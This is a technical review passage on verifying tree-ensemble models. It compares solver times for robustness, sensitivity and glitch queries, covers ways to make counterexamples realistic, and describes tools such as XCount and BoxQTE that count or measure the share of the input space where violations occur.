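Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, measured the growth directly. They trained random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths from 3 to 9, then used the 2016 MILP to check local robustness. They solved it with SCIP, an open-source alternative to Gurobi, on a single core of an AMD EPYC 7543 processor.

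Verification time rose steeply with both the number of trees and their depth. The paper describes the growth as exponential or as a large polynomial, but its conclusion mentions only exponential growth. The measurements do not clearly show which it is. With a tenth of the trees, the search for a suitable radius ran between 10 and more than 1,000 times as fast, which would also fit polynomial growth of degree one to three, or slightly higher, in the number of trees.

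Exponential growth with depth is less surprising, because each additional level can double the number of leaves and therefore the number of constraints. The number of constraints grows only linearly with the number of trees.

This helps explain why the number of trees alone is a poor predictor of running time. In the glitch experiments, Gurobi took 216 seconds per feature for 1,000 trees of depth 4 and 716 seconds for 100 trees of depth 8. If every tree were full, the first ensemble would have 16,000 leaves and the second 25,600.

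Running time also depends on the training data. Ahmad and colleagues trained five models of depth 6 on randomly generated data. The average query took 5.6 seconds with 100 trees, 6.2 with 125, 7.4 with 150, 6.4 with 175 and 16.5 with 200. With 200 trees, the time ranged from 4.4 to 124.5 seconds depending on the feature. These models are much easier to verify than the Higgs model, which has only 100 trees but needed 1,188 seconds, so their modest growth in running time cannot be used to predict the growth for models trained on real data.

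### Boosted models and random forests

Gerlach and colleagues also compared eight training methods on six datasets, including credit, income and fraud data. Ordinary boosted models and one robust variant were the fastest to verify. Most random forests took about ten times as long. Across all methods and datasets, verification times ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds.

The comparison did not control for model size, because an automatic search chose the number of trees and their depth separately for each method, aiming for high accuracy on both the original data and slightly altered inputs. If it chose smaller boosted models, size alone could explain much of the difference. Gerlach and colleagues believe the structure of the resulting MILPs also contributes, but say that separating the two effects needs further work. The ordinary boosted models were also less accurate than the random forests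 on all six datasets.

Models that train quickly can be slow to verify. For the two robust forest methods with the best balance of training time and robustness, verification took 10 to 100 times longer than training. A boosting method that trained more slowly produced similarly robust models, and verifying them took about a tenth of the training time. Verification can therefore take longer than training for someone who verifies every candidate model while choosing its settings.

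### The same models in different studies

Later studies reused several of the models that Chen and colleagues published, which allows a rough comparison across queries. The table gives average seconds per input for local robustness and per feature for the other properties.

| Query and method | Diabetes, ordinary (20 trees) | IJCNN, robust (60 trees) |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness, exact MILP | 0.061 | 2.5 |
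| Local robustness, clique bound | 0.018 | 0.58 |
| Sensitivity, pseudo-Boolean | 5.8 | 331 |
| Sensitivity, SMT | 57 | timed out |
| Glitch, MILP | 0.78 | 29 |
| Glitch, SMT | 1,149 | timed out |

Local robustness takes the least time to check for both models, as expected with only one free input in a small region. Gurobi solved the glitch query, which has three free inputs, in less time than Z3 took on the sensitivity query, which has two. These times do not show that glitches are easier to find than sensitive pairs, because the solvers, encodings and probably the machines differed, and the glitch query's magnitude of 0.001 is a much weaker requirement than the sensitivity query's probability gap of 0.15.

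Models with the same name may not be identical. The robust model for two-class digits has 1,000 trees in the glitch paper and 50 in the 2025 sensitivity paper. The sensitivity paper also labels its IJCNN model robust in one table and ordinary in another, with the same running time in both. The MILP times for local robustness date from 2019, so a current solver might well be faster.

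## Whether a counterexample is realistic, and how many there are

A valid counterexample may describe a case that could never occur. Varshney and colleagues searched for two people who differ only in age but get different predictions from a model that predicts income from census data. The solver returned a pair aged 66 and 86 who have never worked, yet have a job in transport and work 92 hours a week. The constraints allowed this, just as they allowed the negative standard error in the breast-cancer glitch. Handwritten rules can exclude such contradictions, but someone has to think of each one. Varshney and colleagues instead use the training data to guide the search.

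### Preferring common values

One of the two remedies for unrealistic counterexamples is a new objective for the MILP. For each interval between a feature's neighbouring thresholds, the method calculates the share of training records whose value lies in it. The product of an input's shares over all features measures how typical the input is, and the solver looks for the pair of inputs with the highest combined product.

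A product is not linear, but its logarithm is a sum of one term per feature. The threshold variables can select each term in the same way as they select a distance. Suppose that in the two-tree example 50% of the records have x below 2, 10% have x from 2 up to 3, and 40% have a larger x. The term for x is then

ln 0.4 + (ln 0.5 − ln 0.1)p₂ + (ln 0.1 − ln 0.4)p₃

This equals ln 0.5 if both variables are 1, ln 0.1 if only p₃ is 1, and ln 0.4 if both are 0. When only x may vary and δ is 0.62, the input with class 0 must have x from 2 up to 3, but the other input can have x below 2 or from 3 up. The objective is better when x is below 2, because that interval contains 50% of the records and the one from 3 up contains 40%. An interval without records has a share of 0, which has no logarithm, so an implementation has to use a small positive number instead.

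This objective replaces the one that maximises f − f′, so that difference no longer guides the solver's search. The constraints stay the same, so if there is no solution, the proof still covers every input.

Multiplying the shares treats the features as independent, which they rarely are. For the age query, the data-aware search returned two people, aged 33 and 46, each listed as "husband" and "female". The product is high because each value is common in census data, but the combination is very rare.

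### Excluding regions without data

The other remedy excludes combinations of feature values that no training record has. Varshney and colleagues use the SMT solver Z3 to find boxes that contain no records. The solver chooses a few features and bounds each with two of the ensemble's thresholds. One constraint per record requires the record to lie outside the box in at least one feature, and an objective favours large boxes. After finding a box, they exclude that solution and search for another. In the experiments, they allowed at most three conditions per box and stopped the search at 1,500 boxes.

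Each box adds one inequality per input to the MILP. If no record has x from 2 up to 3 and y below 5, the inequality is

p₂ + (1 − p₃) + (1 − q₅) ≥ 1

The constraint fails only when p₂ = 0, p₃ = 1 and q₅ = 1, which is the empty box. As a logical clause, it is "x is below 2, or x is at least 3, or y is at least 5".

### How much closer the counterexamples came

Varshney and colleagues measured the straight-line distance from the training data to the nearest point of the counterexample's cell. They used the whole cell because it doesn't matter which point in it the solver returns.

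| Search | Mean distance | Closer than the ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | – |
| Empty boxes excluded | 0.31 | 80.5% of cases |
| Common values preferred | 0.26 | 76.6% |
| Both | 0.17 | 86.7% |

When the combined method did worse than the ordinary search, its counterexamples were only 0.06 further from the nearest record on average. For the age query on the census model, this distance fell from 0.66 to 0.02. The nearest record there belongs to a man, which suggests that the cell containing the "female husbands" also contains realistic people.

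The distance leaves out the feature that varies, so it can't show whether the changed value is realistic. In one data-aware pair for the IJCNN model, feature 15 changes from 0.41 to 1.17. The reported distance of 0.34 excludes this change, however rare a value of 1.17 may be.

Counterexamples close to the data also reproduce its errors. The two patients whose blood pressures are 70 and 79 both have a skin thickness and an insulin level of 0. So does the nearest training record, probably because the dataset uses 0 for missing measurements.

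### What a proof means after an exclusion

Once the program excludes boxes, the absence of a solution proves only that no counterexample has both inputs outside every excluded box. For example, the inequality above removes the only cell of the two-tree model that has class 0, so the solver finds no sensitive pair for either feature, even though the model still assigns class 0 to (2.5, 4). The proof is useful only if the model never receives an input from an excluded box. A gap in the training data is weak evidence of that, especially if the model is later used on a different population.

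Excluding boxes for both inputs can also hide discrimination. If the data contain no women in some occupation and a box excludes them, the solver can't report a man in that occupation whose prediction would change if he were a woman. One could apply the boxes to only one input, but this takes two queries, because the realistic input may have either the higher or the lower score.

Varshney and colleagues also mention requiring a minimum value for the product of shares. If there were then no solution, that would rule out only pairs whose product meets the minimum.

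A user can get a full proof by repeating the query without the boxes. If that takes too long, the deployed system can refuse any input that lies in a box, which takes little time to check even for 1,500 boxes. The proof then covers every pair of inputs the system accepts.

### Ranges that contain every violation

A filter can also catch inputs that might violate a property. Sato, Kuruma and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model…*, propose sending all such inputs to separate software. Like Einziger and colleagues in the same year, they encoded boosted trees for Z3 and knew of no earlier work that had done so.

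Listing all counterexamples one at a time would take too long, so they grow boxes around them:

1. Find a counterexample and start a box at that point.
2. Extend the box by a small step along one feature and check the added slice with the solver. Keep the slice if it contains a violation.
3. Repeat this in every direction until no new slice contains a violation.
4. Cut the box along slices that were free of violations, and drop the outer pieces that contain none.
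5. Exclude the whole region and search for a counterexample elsewhere.

Suppose the property is that every input to the two-tree model gets class 1, both features run from 0 to 10, and each step is 1. The box starts at (2.5, 4) and grows to cover x from 1.5 to 3.5 and y from 0 to 5. It contains every violation, but the property holds in half of its area. Extending the box from one threshold to the next would give exactly the violating cell.

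The procedure ends when the solver finds no counterexample outside the boxes, so a filter based on the boxes catches every violation. If the procedure stops early, the boxes still show where some violations are, but the filter may miss others.

Sato and colleagues tested the method on a house-price model with 100 trees of depth 3. One property required a house with at least 7,000 square feet of living space to cost at least $500,000. Finding the ranges took 822 solver calls and 18 minutes. The ranges begin at 6,977 square feet, below the size at which the property applies, and step 4 reduced their volume by only 26%.

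Larger steps and fewer cuts save time but make the filter reject more harmless inputs. For a different property and a model with 180 trees, coarser settings reduced the time from 23 hours to 8 but almost tripled the volume of inputs rejected. Sato and colleagues consider the method practical for models with fewer than about 200 trees and a depth below 5.

### Counting sensitive cells

A model with one sensitive pair and a model with millions give the same answer to a yes-or-no query. Naik and colleagues therefore count the sensitive cells. A cell is sensitive if it has a partner that meets these conditions:

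- The two cells agree in every threshold variable of the features that must stay the same.
- They differ in at most d threshold variables.
- Their raw scores differ by more than G.

A cell can be sensitive even if the class doesn't change. In the two-tree example, when only x varies, d = 1 and G = 2, five of the six cells are sensitive. Two of those five have y of at least 5, where the class is always 1.

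The tool XCount uses algebraic decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions that end in a number. The questions are in a fixed order, identical parts are stored only once, and software can add or subtract two diagrams directly. In principle, one could add up the diagrams of all the trees, subtract a copy for the second input and count the cells, but the diagram of the sum soon becomes too large for memory.

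XCount avoids this by solving a separate subproblem for each pair of intervals that the sensitive feature can fall in across the two inputs. Fixing these intervals removes all tests of that feature from the trees. The tool then subtracts the two versions of each tree before adding up the differences, so a tree that doesn't test the feature contributes nothing. The remaining diagram is often small enough for an exact count.

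The subproblems overlap, so adding their counts would give too high a total. In the example, comparing x < 2 with 2 ≤ x < 3 gives two sensitive cells, and comparing 2 ≤ x < 3 with x ≥ 3 gives four. The cell with 2 ≤ x < 3 and y < 5 appears in both, so there are five distinct cells instead of six.

To estimate the number of different cells, XCount keeps a random sample of the cells found so far. For each new subproblem, it removes any sampled cells that also belong to that subproblem, then samples the subproblem's cells at the current rate. A cell that appears in several subproblems is therefore no more likely to be in the final sample than a cell that appears in one. When the sample becomes too large, XCount discards about half of it at random and halves the rate. The estimate is the final sample size divided by the final rate.

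Naik and colleagues prove that the estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses ε and δ. (This δ is unrelated to the score margin.) With both set to 0.1, as in their experiments, the sample never exceeds about 6,600 cells, however large the total is. Halving ε would quadruple that limit.

A reimplementation that follows the published pseudocode literally would halve the estimate. Each solution of a subproblem represents two cells, one for each interval, but the pseudocode bases the sample size on the number of solutions. The reported accuracy suggests that the tool itself handles this correctly.

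The benchmark has 3,194 instances from ten datasets, with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. Each run had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. With d set to 1, the tools compared only neighbouring intervals.

| Method | Instances solved |
|---|---|
| XCount | 1,552 |
| Ganak, an exact counter for logical formulas | 721 |
| ApproxMC, an approximate counter | 579 |
| One diagram for the whole ensemble | 153 |

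Where Ganak provided an exact count, 99% of XCount's estimates were within 10% of it, though these were probably the easier instances. XCount solved fewer than half of the instances with more than 400 thresholds. Checking whether even one pair exists is much easier, and the improved MILP did so even on models with 800 trees.

### Measuring the violating share of the input space

Zhao and colleagues had already published a method, BoxQTE, in December 2025, although Naik and colleagues write that they know of no earlier quantitative work on sensitivity or fairness in tree ensembles. For the confidence-based versions of fairness and global robustness described earlier, BoxQTE calculates the share of inputs with confidence above κ that have no partner in the other class within the permitted changes.

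BoxQTE uses Z3 to list pairs of leaf combinations that contain a violation, and calculates each pair's violating region from its two boxes. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5 for both features of the two-tree model. The class 0 box has x from 2 to 3 and y below 5. Widening it by the tolerance makes it overlap the box with x below 2. The overlap has x from 1.5 to 2 and y below 5.5, and it contains all the inputs in the second box that are within the tolerance of an input in the class 0 box.

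The tool can stop at any time and still give reliable bounds. The lower bound counts every unexamined input as violating, and the upper bound counts it as safe. Examining the largest boxes first narrows the range sooner. In one run, the bounds were 0.014 apart after 250 seconds with this ordering, compared with 0.605 without it.

Zhao and colleagues tested models with 50 trees of depth 3 on five datasets. BoxQTE calculated the exact share of the input space with violations in all 25 tasks, in 131 seconds on average. A method that repeatedly splits the input space, adapted from work on neural networks, finished at most nine tasks within its ten-minute limit. With the other features held fixed, changing a person's age could change the class for 8.2% of the input space in a bank-marketing model, 0.36% in a census model and 0.04% in a credit model. In the credit model, BoxQTE then sampled almost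 a million violating inputs, taking 32 seconds in total, while the best of four testing tools found 1,930 in an hour.

| | XCount | BoxQTE |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Number of cells | Share of the input space |
| Violation | Raw scores differ by more than G | Class changes, and at least one prediction is confident |
| Permitted change | Number of thresholds crossed | Distance in the feature's own units |
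| Result | Estimate with a stated error and confidence | Certain bounds that meet at the exact share |
| Largest models tested | 100 trees, depth 6 | 50 trees, depth 3 |

### Cells, volume and cases in use

Neither quantity measures how often violations occur in use. In the two-tree model, changing x can change the class exactly when y is below 5, which covers three of the six cells, or 50%. If another tree split y at 7 but barely affected the score, there would be nine cells and the share would fall to 33%, although the model would behave almost as before.

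Adding that threshold would not change the sensitive share of the input space, but the range chosen for each feature does affect it. The sensitive region, where y is below 5, fills a quarter of the space if y runs from 0 to 20 and a tenth if y runs from 0 to 50. With either range, if only 2% of real cases have y below 5, only 2% are affected.

Counts can still help compare models if all the models use the same cells. Naik and colleagues trained census models with different strengths of L1 regularisation, a penalty on large leaf values, and divided the input space into cells using the thresholds of all the models in each comparison. Stronger penalties generally reduced the number of sensitive cells, while accuracy stayed at about 86%.

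They also suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. With an error of up to 10%, the estimate would have to be at most 0.9% to support the conclusion that the model meets this limit. Even then, the sensitive cells could contain anywhere from none to most of the bank's applicants.

A user can estimate without a solver the share of actual cases whose class can change when one feature varies. The user takes a random sample of cases and, for each case, evaluates the model once per interval of that feature, keeping the other features fixed. With 20 thresholds, this takes 21 evaluations per case. If the class can change for 20 of 1,000 cases, the estimated share is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. If five such features may vary together, each case has about 4 million combinations, so a solver query with the remaining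 features fixed is more practical.
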